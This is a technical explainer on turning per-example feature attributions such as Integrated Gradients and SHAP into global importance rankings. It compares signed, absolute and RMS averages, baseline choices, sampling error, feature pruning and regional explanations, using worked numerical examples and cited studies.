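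Comparing RMS with the mean absolute value shows how concentrated a feature's effect is. If a feature has the same effect in a fraction p of the examples and none in the rest, RMS is 1/√p times the mean absolute value. For x₄, p is 0.01, so the ratio is 10. RMS is also more sensitive to large errors. One wrong attribution of 1,000 among 10,000 examples adds 0.1 to the mean absolute value, but it makes the RMS at least 10.

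The normalised mean pushes x₄ down even further than the mean absolute does, because an example in which x₄ contributes 20 units counts no more than any other. It can also magnify noise. If an example's only attributions are 0.001 and −0.001, each of those two features gets half of that example's weight.

Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from the data, removes x₁ from the ranking because x₁ never differs from its baseline value. The average baseline value for x₄ is 0.01, so its attribution is 19.8 when x₄ is 1 and −0.2 when x₄ is 0. The rare large attributions and the common small ones each add 0.198 to the mean absolute attribution of x₄, which roughly doubles to 0.40.

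### When signs cancel

Averaging signed attributions understates the importance of features that raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others, because the positive and negative values cancel. Flipping x₂ always changes the output by 6, but its mean signed attribution is 0.

Serramazza and colleagues use the absolute value of the mean attribution and the mean absolute attribution to select which parts of a time series to keep. They intend the first score to play down features with mixed effects, and the second to find the most active features. They sort the features by each score, cut each list where the scores level off, and keep only the features that remain on both. On real datasets this removed 80 to 90 per cent of the data, and classifiers trained on the rest were about as accurate as those trained on everything. They computed attributions with ablation and sampled Shapley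 values, but the selection works the same way with IG.

Requiring a feature to pass both tests can discard interactions. In the four-feature model with a zero baseline, the largest drop in each sorted list is from 1 to 0.2. Cutting there leaves only x₁ on the signed list, and x₂, x₃ and x₁ on the unsigned one. Only x₁ is on both lists, and it never varies, so it can't help distinguish one example from another.

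Signs can also cancel within an example, before any averaging over the dataset. Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, compute an attribution for each signal at each time step. They add up a signal's attributions over time, either with or without their signs, and then average over examples. Suppose a signal has attributions of 4 and −1 at two time steps in one example, and −4 and 1 in another:

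| When the signs are dropped | Global score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| After adding up each example's time steps | 3 |
| At every time step | 5 |

Papry and colleagues then remove signals whose global score is close to zero. If they kept the signs throughout, they would remove this one. Their rankings showed that weather data contributed little to predictions of radio link failures, and a model redesigned from those rankings, with half as many parameters, predicted failures better than the original. This supports their pruning in this application, but it doesn't establish which way of adding up attributions is best.

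### What signed means add up to

The signed mean has one advantage over the other rules, which is that it keeps completeness. For each example x⁽ʲ⁾, the IG attributions sum to F(x⁽ʲ⁾) − F(x′). Averaging both sides over the examples gives

Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ F(x⁽ʲ⁾) − F(x′).

The signed means therefore sum to the average output minus the output at the baseline. In the four-feature model, they sum to 1.2, the average output, because the output at the zero baseline is 0.

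The mean absolute values sum to 4.2 and the RMS values to 6, and neither total corresponds to a change in output. Analysts often convert mean absolute values to percentages, which would give x₂ 1.5/4.2, or 36 per cent. This is a share of the total absolute attribution, not of the output or its variation.

With Expected Gradients, completeness makes the features' signed means sum to the average output of the examples minus the average output of the baselines. If the examples and baselines come from the same distribution, that difference is 0, and so is each feature's signed mean.

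To see why, write IGᵢ(x, x′) for the attribution of feature i at input x with baseline x′. Swapping the input and the baseline means following the same line in the opposite direction. The average slope along the line stays the same, but the feature's change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, becomes x′ᵢ − xᵢ. Therefore

IGᵢ(x′, x) = −IGᵢ(x, x′).

Now suppose that an analyst uses all n examples as baselines for one another. The signed mean of feature i is

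(1/n²) Σⱼ Σₖ IGᵢ(x⁽ʲ⁾, x⁽ᵏ⁾).

Each pair of different examples appears twice in this sum, once in each direction, and the two attributions cancel. An example paired with itself gives 0, so the sum is 0. The average attribution is also 0 when x and x′ are drawn independently from one distribution, because the pair (x, x′) is as likely as (x′, x).

Hentschel reports signed means of zero for Expected Gradients in the earlier example F = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, and explains them by the symmetry of the data. The swap argument shows that they would be zero for skewed data too, and for any model for which IG is defined. The averages over a million examples were:

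| Baseline | Signed mean, x₁ | Signed mean, x₂ | Mean absolute, x₁ | Mean absolute, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 0.80 |
| Neutral inputs | 0.44 | −0.44 | 1.68 | 0.87 |

The signed means for the neutral inputs also sum to zero, because the average prediction equals the neutral prediction. The individual means aren't zero, because inputs with a neutral prediction differ from the data as a whole. The signed means depend heavily on the baseline here, but the mean absolute attributions rank x₁ first with all three baselines.

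If baselines come from the training set and examples from the test set, the signed mean attributions will usually be close to zero but not exactly zero. Sorting features by these means gives a ranking that mostly reflects sampling noise or differences between the two sets.

Signed means are useful only if the baseline is fixed or the baselines come from a different group than the inputs. For example, suppose a bank's accepted applications have an average logit of 2 and its rejected ones −1. With the accepted applications as baselines, the signed means for the rejected ones sum to −3, and each feature's signed mean is its contribution to that gap.

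### Absolute values before or after averaging over baselines

Expected Gradients involves two averages, one over baselines and one over examples. Hentschel notes that their order doesn't matter for signed means. For mean absolute values, the result depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after averaging over the baselines.

In the example model F = a + 0.8b, a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, b is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the baselines come from the same data. When a = 0, its attributions from the three possible baseline values are 1, 0 and −1. These average to 0, but their absolute values average to 0.67. When a is −1 or 1, its attributions never have opposite signs, so the result is 1 whether we take absolute values before or after averaging.

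| Order | Mean absolute, a | Mean absolute, b |
|---|---|---|
| Average over baselines, then drop the signs | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Drop the signs, then average over baselines | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The order of the two steps decides which feature ranks first. Hentschel averages over the baselines first, so that the global score summarises the same attributions that explain the individual predictions. This is the better default because anyone who checks the ranking against single examples will find that the numbers agree.

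Using too few baselines can undo that choice. With one random baseline per example, there is nothing to average before dropping the signs, so a's expected score is 0.89 even if the analyst meant to calculate the version that gives 0.67. Hentschel shows that sampling error can only raise the expected mean absolute attribution, while signed means stay correct on average.

RMS has the same problem. In the four-feature model, x₂ gets an attribution of 6 or −6 from one in four baselines and 0 from the others. With a single random baseline per example, its RMS is about 3 instead of 1.5, and the RMS of x₄ is about 2.81 instead of 1.99, which reverses the correct ranking. The mean absolute attributions in this model don't change, because within an example, a feature's attributions from different baselines never have opposite signs.

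Software that also samples random points along the line instead of integrating adds more of this noise. A simple check is to double the number of samples per example and see whether the mean absolute values or RMS values fall.

### The case for RMS in linear models

Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, use RMS to find genes whose regulation differs between people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They train a model on each group, subtract one model's SHAP values from the other's, and take the RMS of the differences over many cells. They acknowledge that the mean absolute value is more common, and justify RMS by its behavior in a linear model.

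In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight and x̄ᵢ its mean. IG with the mean as the baseline gives the same value, whether or not the features are independent. The RMS is then

√(wᵢ² Var(xᵢ)) = |wᵢ| × sd(xᵢ),

where sd is the standard deviation. If the features all have a standard deviation of 1, RMS ranks them by the size of their weights, which is a common way to rank features in a linear model.

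Averaging absolute attributions multiplies each weight by a number that depends on the shape of the feature's distribution. For features with a standard deviation of 1, this number is 1 for a fair coin flip, 0.80 for a normal distribution and 0.20 for a flag that is on in 1 per cent of cases. Three such features with equal weights would therefore get quite different scores, although they contribute equally to the variance of the output.

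This argument is less convincing when features interact. In the four-feature model, 3x₂x₃ has a variance of 9 and 20x₄ has a variance of 3.96, but RMS still ranks x₄ above both x₂ and x₃. IG gives each of the two interacting features half of the product, so each has an RMS of only 1.5. If the analyst treats x₂ and x₃ as a single feature, its RMS is 3 and it ranks first. The mean absolute attribution also rises from 1.5 to 3, so both rules give lower scores to features that share an effect.

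### Averages for classes and categories

Averaging attributions within each class can reveal directions that an overall average hides, as with petal size in the iris example. It also makes signed means useful with Expected Gradients. In the four-feature model, the signed mean of x₄ is 19.8 among cases where x₄ = 1 and −0.2 among the rest. The two means cancel only when weighted by the groups' shares of the data, 1 and 99 per cent.

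For a classifier, the analyst also has to decide whether to explain the same class in every example or whichever class the model predicted. Suppose the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is 2a, where a is −1 or 1 equally often and the baseline is zero. If the analyst always explains the cat logit minus the dog logit, the attributions of a are 2 and −2, and their signed mean is 0. If the analyst explains the predicted class's logit minus the other's, both attributions are 2, so the signed mean is 2. This second mean measures how much a supports the predicted class on average, whether that class is cat or dog.

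Ranking a categorical feature requires combining the scores of its one-hot columns. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, define the Feature Value Impact of a column as its mean absolute IG attribution across examples, and the Feature-Impact of the whole feature as the sum over its columns. With a zero baseline, the columns for categories that don't apply get no attribution, so each example contributes the absolute value of only one attribution, however many categories there are.

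With other baselines, Feature-Impact can exaggerate a feature's effect. The earlier house-price model starts from 10 and adds 1, 3 or 2 for a house in the north, south or west, with a third of the houses in each area. If the baseline is the average row, a house in the south gets attributions of 2 for "south", −0.33 for "north" and −0.67 for "west". Its location raises the price by 1 compared with the average, but the absolute values of its attributions add up to 3.

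| Location score, with the average row as baseline | Model starting from 10 | Equivalent model starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-Impact | 2.67 | 16 |
| Add up each house's columns, then take the mean absolute | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both models predict the same price for every house, so it makes no sense for location to be six times as important in one as in the other. Adding the signed attributions within each house before averaging across houses avoids this difference.

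### Frequent and rare words

Ranking words is further complicated by how often they occur, which ranges from once to thousands of times. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that summing a word's scores over its occurrences favours frequent words. Even if a classifier ignores "the", small errors in thousands of scores can add up to a large total. Dividing the sum by the number of occurrences favours rare words, because a word that occurs once needs only one high score to have a high average.

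Mor and colleagues study this problem with Anchor, a method that looks for words that hold a prediction in place. A word is an anchor in a document if the classifier very probably keeps its decision when other words change at random but that word stays. They count the occurrences in which each word is an anchor, A⁺, and those in which it isn't, A⁻. Their corrected score for a word w is based on

(1/α) × A⁺(w)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w)/ΣA⁻,

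where the sums run over all words and α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. The second term subtracts the false anchors that a word would be expected to produce, given how often it occurs elsewhere.

Suppose that a spam classifier's documents contain 300 anchors and 9,700 other words, and that α is 0.5:

| Word | Times an anchor | Other occurrences | Share of occurrences | Corrected score |
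|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 970 | 0.03 | 0.100 |
| refund | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.158 |
| a misspelling | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

"The" ranks first by count, the misspelling ranks first by share, and "refund" ranks first by the corrected score. In a spam-detection example, Mor and colleagues found that deleting the top words under their approach lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting the top words by sum or average.

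The same bias affects IG scores. If "the" has attributions of 0.01 or −0.01 in each of 10,000 occurrences, their absolute values sum to 100, while those of 50 occurrences of "awful" at −0.8 sum to 40. Averaging the absolute values fixes this, but a misspelling that occurs once with an attribution of 1.2 would then rank above both. One remedy is to calculate each average as if the word had ten extra occurrences with a score of 0. The scores become 0.01 for "the", 0.67 for "awful" and 0.11 for the misspelling. Another is to require a minimum number of occurrences. Either number is a judgement.

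Dividing each word's summed attribution by the number of documents doesn't remove the bias towards frequent words, because the divisor is the same for every word and so the ranking doesn't change. The same bias affects rare flags in tabular data. In the four-feature model, the mean absolute attribution of x₄ is 0.2 over all cases, which is relevant to the average case. Over only the cases where x₄ is 1, it is 20, and this is the number that matters to someone whose case has the flag.

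### What a report of a ranking must state

Readers can't interpret or reproduce a ranking labelled only "feature importance (Integrated Gradients)". The report should state:

- The output, including whether it is a logit, a probability or a difference, and whether the class is fixed or predicted.
- The features, including how the analyst combined pixels, time steps, word pieces or categories.
- The examples, including their number, their source and any filtering, for instance to correct predictions.
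- The baseline or the distribution of baselines, and the number of baselines per example.
- The number of integration steps and the largest completeness gaps.
- The averaging rule, the stage at which the analyst dropped the signs, and what the average is over.
- The scores themselves, with some measure of how much they vary between samples.

The choice of output matters even in logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features, called the logit, into a probability. Chalasani and colleagues prove that IG here divides the change in probability among the features in the same proportions as the change in the logit. Features therefore rank the same within each example whichever output is used, but their global rankings can differ. Suppose that feature a adds 2 to the logit in three-fifths of the examples, b adds 6 in the rest, and the baseline logit is 0. The mean logit attributions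 are 1.2 for a and 2.4 for b, but the mean probability attributions are 0.23 for a and 0.20 for b.

Comparing scores between models also requires outputs on the same scale. Dibaeinia and Sinha trained separate models for each gene, so they first rescaled every gene's activity to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee comparable scores, especially when some genes have noisier data than others.

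Reporting the scores shows which features are nearly tied, and repeating the calculation on random resamples of the examples shows which positions in the ranking are unstable. A sample of 1,000 cases from the four-feature model contains about ten with x₄ = 1 on average, but roughly one sample in fifteen contains five or fewer. In those samples, the RMS of x₄ with a zero baseline is at most 1.41, and x₄ drops from first place to below x₂ and x₃.

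## What averaging loses and what it gains

A global ranking replaces each feature's column of attributions with one number, so it can't show which examples a feature mattered for. Comparing RMS with mean absolute scores can show that a feature's effect is concentrated in a few predictions, but it can't identify them. The analyst can easily find them in the full table by listing the examples with the largest attributions for each top feature. It is harder to recover whether a feature raises or lowers the output and which other features it acts with, because the attributions for single examples may not show these clearly either.

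### Effects that reverse

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* illustrates both of these losses with a simulation. Three independent features take values evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome is

Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the square bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The slope for X₂ is therefore −6 when X₃ is negative and 6 when it isn't.

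The paper fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 1,000 simulated cases. To draw a partial dependence plot for X₂, it set X₂ to the same value in every case, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for other values. The averaged curve was almost flat, as if X₂ hardly mattered, but the separate curves for individual cases either rose or fell steeply. For X₁ the separate curves all rose, so averaging them lost little.

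Mean absolute attributions would not miss X₂, because they ignore signs, but they hide the reversal. A model that had learned the formula exactly would have these scores:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, mean absolute | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| IG from zero, mean absolute | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

SHAP gives the three features equal scores, although X₁ acts alone and the other two act only together. IG gives nothing to X₃, which decides the direction of X₂'s effect. The slope for X₃ is zero except at the step, and the line from the zero baseline touches the step only at its start, where X₂ is 0 and the switch makes no difference. (A network with a steep but smooth switch would give X₃ a score close to zero.)

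Keeping the signs when averaging doesn't reveal a feature's direction either. The output always increases with X₁, but X₁'s attribution is 3X₁, which is negative for half the cases, so its signed mean is 0. An attribution's sign depends on both the direction of the slope and whether the feature is above or below its baseline. An analyst can find a feature's direction by correlating its attributions with its values. The correlation is 1 for X₁. For X₂ it is 0 overall, but 1 among cases with X₃ ≥ 0 and −1 among the rest. A scatter plot of X₂'s attributions against its values would show this dependence on X₃ if the analyst thought to colour the points by X₃.

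### Cancelling inside one attribution

Opposing effects can also cancel within a single example's attribution, before any averaging. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) split a model into a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each group of features. Interventional SHAP fills in missing features with values from other examples, whether or not those examples match the known features. They prove that a feature's interventional SHAP value is its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

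Their example is F = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. At the point (1, −0.7), the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore 0, although x₁ affects the output both on its own and through the interaction.

Taking absolute values afterwards can't recover effects that have already cancelled within an attribution. Suppose the two features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attribution of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂, both for SHAP and for IG from zero. When x₂ = −1, this attribution is 0, even though changing x₁ from −1 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −2. The mean absolute attribution of x₁ is 1, because the absolute attribution is 2 for half the examples and 0 for the other half.

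Hiabu and colleagues propose taking the absolute value of each component before adding them up. In this example, that gives x₁ a score of 2. Alternatively, they suggest reporting a separate score for each interaction, which would also have shown that X₂ and X₃ act together in the earlier simulation.

A model with d features can have up to 2ᵈ − 1 main effects and interactions, so computing an exact decomposition is practical only for models built from parts that each use a few features. If one decision tree uses features 1 and 2 and another uses features 3, 4 and 5, decomposing their sum takes 10 averages over the data instead of 31. A typical neural network doesn't split into such small parts.

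### Dropping features with low scores

A feature can affect a model's output even when its global SHAP score is exactly zero, so removing features with scores near zero, as analysts often do, can discard ones the model uses. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows this with a counterexample in which all the data lie on a ring in a two-feature plane. The model's output on the ring clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the ring.

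This is possible because interventional SHAP combines feature values from different examples, and many of these combinations fall outside the ring. The model's outputs there don't affect real predictions, but they do affect the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the plane into a grid and used a linear program to choose the output in each cell. They required the first feature's SHAP values to be 0 on the ring and maximised the difference in output between two points that differed only in that feature.

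A version with four points can be checked by hand. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in equal numbers, and let F = x₁(1 − 4x₂²). F equals x₁ on all four points.

At (1, 0), SHAP averages the effect of x₁ over two orders:

- If x₁ comes first, x₂ takes its values from the data. The output is 1 when x₂ = 0 and −3 when x₂ is −1 or 1, which averages −1. The average output over the data is 0, so x₁ gets −1.
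- If x₂ comes first, the average output with x₂ = 0 is 0. Setting x₁ to 1 raises it to 1, so x₁ gets 1.

The two effects average to 0. The same calculation gives x₁ a SHAP value of 0 at the other three points.

| Point | Output | SHAP, x₁ | SHAP, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking puts x₂ first, with a mean absolute score of 0.5, and x₁ last, with 0. An analyst who trusted it would drop x₁ and keep x₂. That would be a mistake, because on this data x₁ alone determines the output, whereas the output can be either 1 or −1 when x₂ = 0.

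The remedy is to compute the scores over the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the features take separately. For the four points, this is the nine points whose coordinates are each −1, 0 or 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model ignores that feature there. At (1, 1), for example, x₁ has a SHAP value of −2.

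In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately before running SHAP, then averages the absolute values as usual. Shuffling keeps each feature's own distribution but removes the dependence between features, so every combination of their values can appear. In a large shuffled version of the four-point data, x₁ and x₂ both score about 0.5, so x₁ no longer looks safe to drop.

Scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. It applies to a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. The same bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, a popular way to approximate SHAP values by regression, regardless of how close its estimates are to the true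 values.

The bound is useful only when the score is very small. With ten features, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 requires a score of 0.0001 or less. At a score of 0.0025 the guarantee is useless, because a model that always predicts 0.5 would meet it. The error is also averaged over shuffled data. In the four-point example, the real points make up only half of that data, so the error on them could be up to twice the bound.

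Shuffling protects against wrongly dropping a feature, but it can't identify every feature that an analyst could drop. If the model uses one of two identical columns, that column will still have a high score after shuffling, although a retrained model could use the other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to make a common practice sound, and they say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

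### A zero score from Integrated Gradients

The theorem concerns SHAP, and it doesn't carry over to IG with a zero baseline. Consider a model for positive x₂:

F = x₂ × g(x₁/x₂), where g(r) = −2r³ + 9r² − 12r + 5.

At (1, 1) the ratio is 1 and g(1) = 0, so the output is 0. At (2, 1) the ratio is 2 and g(2) = 1, so the output is 1. Only x₁ differs between the two points, so it must be responsible for the change.

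On the line from zero to either point, x₁ and x₂ grow in proportion, so their ratio stays the same. The slope for x₁ depends only on the ratio:

∂F/∂x₁ = g′(x₁/x₂) = −6(r − 1)(r − 2).

This is 0 when r is 1 or 2, so the slope for x₁ is 0 everywhere along both lines. IG therefore attributes 0 to x₁ and the whole output to x₂ at both points.

| Point | Output | IG, x₁ | IG, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
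| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This doesn't violate Sensitivity(a), which applies only when an input differs from its own baseline in one feature. Both points differ from the baseline (0, 0) in two. With (1, 1) as the baseline for (2, 1), only x₁ changes, and IG attributes the full output change of 1 to it.

If a dataset contained only these two points, x₁ would have a score of 0 under every averaging rule, and x₂, which never varies, would rank first. Shuffling the columns wouldn't help, because it produces the same two points. Expected Gradients does help, because it draws baselines from the data, which gives x₁ a mean absolute score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.

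The example is contrived, since a dataset with a normal spread of ratios would not give x₁ a score of 0. At (1.5, 1), for instance, its attribution is 2.25. Expected Gradients does not fully solve the problem. On the four-point data, it gives x₁ a mean absolute score of 0.17 and x₂ a score of 0.33, so x₁ still ranks last even though it alone determines the output. A low score is therefore a reason to test whether the model can do without a feature, but not a sufficient reason to remove it.

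### What more examples can and can't fix

Averaging helps mainly because independent errors cancel. Suppose a feature contributes 0.2 to every prediction, but each attribution has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. One attribution can't establish the sign of the contribution. Taking a signed mean divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of the number of examples, so it falls to 0.05 with 100 examples and 0.005 with 10,000.

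Averaging doesn't cancel errors that the examples share. With ten steps, the right-endpoint rule's result for x² is 10 per cent too high at every x, so the average is also 10 per cent too high. An unsuitable baseline has the same kind of effect on every example.

Averaging also separates recurring patterns from single cases. An analyst may learn little about the model from one prediction that depends heavily on an unusual feature.

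A larger sample helps mean absolute attributions less than signed means, because errors can't cancel once their signs are dropped. If an unused feature's attributions are zero-mean normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean absolute value approaches 0.5 × √(2/π), or about 0.40, as the sample grows, while their signed mean approaches zero.

| Examples | Signed mean | Mean absolute attribution |
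|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.005 | 0.40 ± 0.003 |

The figures after the ± are standard errors. More examples make the score more precise, but it converges to 0.40 instead of 0. A second feature that contributes 0.3 to every prediction, with the same noise, would score 0.47. The signed means, 0 and 0.3, separate the two features much more clearly.

For IG, this floor comes from training, which rarely leaves the weights of a useless feature at exactly zero. The model then uses the feature slightly, so IG correctly gives it a nonzero attribution, even though the feature doesn't help predict new data. If the network completely ignores a feature, the slope for that feature is 0 everywhere, and IG gives it exactly 0 even with few steps or few baselines. Methods that fit a regression to sampled inputs, such as KernelSHAP, can spread their sampling error over every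 feature, including unused ones.

*General Pitfalls* shows this with 20 random features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. A boosted-tree model (which adds up many small decision trees) overfitted the training data, and every feature it used received a SHAP score above zero. To estimate how high an irrelevant feature can score in a real analysis, one can add a column of random numbers before training and check its score. There is little reason to trust the importance of features that score no higher than this column.

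### How certain the order is

A bootstrap measures how much a ranking depends on which examples were sampled. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the examples, with replacement, recomputes the scores, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of a feature's scores form an interval for its importance, and the middle 95 per cent of its ranks form an interval for its position. The model and the attributions stay the same, so this requires almost no extra computation.

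A bootstrap interval that excludes zero doesn't show that a feature matters. With 10,000 examples, even the pure noise in the table would have an interval of about 0.39 to 0.41. The interval has to be compared with the floor or with another feature.

Comparing two features within each example is a better test of whether one ranks above the other than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The analyst subtracts one feature's absolute attribution from the other's in every example and tests whether the average difference is zero. If two features score 0.50 and 0.47, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error with 1,000 examples is 0.019, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.006, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

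Testing many pairs of features produces false positives. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent level, nine or ten of these would appear to differ even if all the features were equally important. A stricter threshold reduces this risk. Reporting groups of features that the data can't separate is often more informative than giving every feature its own rank.

All these intervals describe uncertainty about one trained model, which *General Pitfalls* distinguishes from the uncertainty that comes from training. In another simulation, the outcome is the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature has no effect. Ten random forests were each trained on a new sample of 100 cases, and the paper compares their average curves for the tenth feature with curves from a single forest. A single curve could suggest an effect that was due to chance, either in the cases used to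 draw it or in the training of the forest.

Someone auditing a model already in use needs only that model's bootstrap intervals, but anyone using the ranking to learn about the data should also retrain the model several times on resampled data and compare the rankings. If two columns contain almost the same information, one training run may rely on the first and another on the second. The rankings could then disagree even if the bootstrap intervals are narrow in both runs.

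### Adding direction and fit to the ranking

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds direction and uncertainty to the usual SHAP ranking. The method selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs using only those features. The table lists each feature's SHAP score next to its regression coefficient, with a standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value. It also reports the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces, and its stability, which measures how little the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the examples.

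A feature can have the largest mean absolute SHAP value without having any overall direction. For example, let F = 2(x₁² − 1) + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features. Their mean absolute SHAP values are 1.94 and 0.80, but their coefficients in a linear fit to F are 0 and 1. The coefficient of x₁ is 0 because raising x₁ increases F when x₁ is positive and lowers it when x₁ is negative, and these effects cancel on average.

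In a synthetic test with 100 repetitions, 56 per cent of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. The table gave the correct sign for the truly linear features every time, and it assigned a strong direction to a feature without one in about 7 per cent of cases. The results on real datasets, with random forests as the models, varied widely:

| Dataset | Selected features without a clear direction | Fidelity | Average change in coefficients after resampling |
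|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0% | 0.98 | 1% |
| Air quality | 19% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Bike sharing | 36% | 0.40 | 13% |
| California house prices | 12% | 0.80 | 65% |

For the house prices, the regression reproduced the model's outputs well, but its coefficients were unstable, which a reader could not tell from their signs and p-values alone. This can happen when the selected features are highly correlated. If F = x₁ + x₂ and the correlation between the features is 0.99, the regression fits perfectly, but a small sampling error can shift weight from one coefficient to the other by a hundred times the size of the error.

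As Kim, Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the confidence intervals also treat the selected features as fixed, although a different sample might have led to a different selection. The bootstrap tests the coefficients but not the SHAP ranking. In a test with known reference coefficients, the intervals contained the right value at least 97 per cent of the time on six datasets, but only 75 per cent on the house prices.

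A regression coefficient is also an average, so it can hide a reversal. In the simulation with X₁, X₂ and X₃, the table would show a positive coefficient for X₁ and about zero for the other two. Its fidelity would be only 0.20, so the analyst could at least see that a linear summary misses most of what the model does.

### Several averages instead of one

Computing separate averages for groups of similar examples can preserve much of what a single average loses. This is simple if the analyst knows which feature to split on. In the simulation, dividing the cases by the sign of X₃ gives two groups, and X₂ has a constant slope within each. Finding the groups is difficult when nobody knows where to split.

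In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) look for groups of examples in which the same features matter. For each feature, they train a second model without it and measure how much worse that model predicts each example. This gives each example one score per feature, and a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar scores. The average scores in a cluster serve as the explanation for all its members. A new example joins the cluster whose members have the closest feature values. These scores measure a feature's predictive value within a region, which is different from what averages of IG measure.

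One of the test functions equals x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. All the features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Over the whole dataset, the average increase in squared error is 1/6 for each of x₁ to x₄, so a global ranking ranks them equally. Within the region where x₆ is negative, the increase is 1/3 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₃ and x₄.

They measured how many of the features that a method ranked highest for an example were ones that the function really used there, leaving out the switching features. Here 1 is perfect, and the averages cover 50 runs:

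| Method | Switching sums | With squares and roots | With products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One global average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Regional averages | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Regional averages, true regions given | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The regional method did best throughout, but interactions made the regions much harder to find. The comparison may be unfair to SHAP. For the switching sums with x₆ negative, the exact SHAP values of x₁ and x₃ are 0.75x₁ and 0.25x₃. With these values, about 80 per cent of SHAP's top two features should be correct, but the table gives 41 per cent. SHAP does give some credit to x₃ and x₄, which have no effect in that region, because its calculation includes outputs for positive x₆.

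An analyst who already has attributions could cluster them instead of training extra models. Amoukou and Brunel tried this with SHAP values on a diabetes dataset, averaging the values within each cluster. They then set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the predictions worsened. The cluster averages did no better than the original SHAP values, and the regional method beat both. This is weak evidence against clustering, because a cluster average simplifies the original values and would be useful even if it only came close to performing as well. A comparison with a single global ranking would be more relevant.

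A failure case in the same paper shows that the choice of what to cluster matters. Let F = x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative. Leaving out either feature increases the squared error by x₂² in both regions, so clustering on these losses can't separate the regions. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also clustering on the signed errors, which are x₂ in one region and −x₂ in the other. But this doesn't help if x₂ is equally often positive and negative, because an example with x₂ = 0.5 in one region has the same scores as one with x₂ = −0.5 in the other.

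Slopes separate these regions because the slope for x₂ is 1 throughout one region and −1 throughout the other. Clustering on IG's average slopes, before multiplying them by each feature's change, would also separate the two groups in the simulation where X₃ reverses the effect of X₂.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects representative explanations without averaging them. It starts with several hundred local explanations, each a simple model, such as a linear formula, that approximates the original model near one example. Many of these explanations work almost as well for other examples, so most are redundant. The procedure adds explanations to a short list one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit when every example uses the best explanation on the list. This guarantees at least 63 per cent of the improvement that the best possible list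 of the same length would achieve.

In the reversing simulation, a list of two formulas, 3X₁ + 6X₂ and 3X₁ − 6X₂, would cover every input, but it wouldn't show that X₃ determines which formula applies. An analyst could find this out by training a small decision tree to predict the formula from the features. Amoukou and Brunel did this with their clusters for the switching sums, and the tree's first split was on the sign of x₆.

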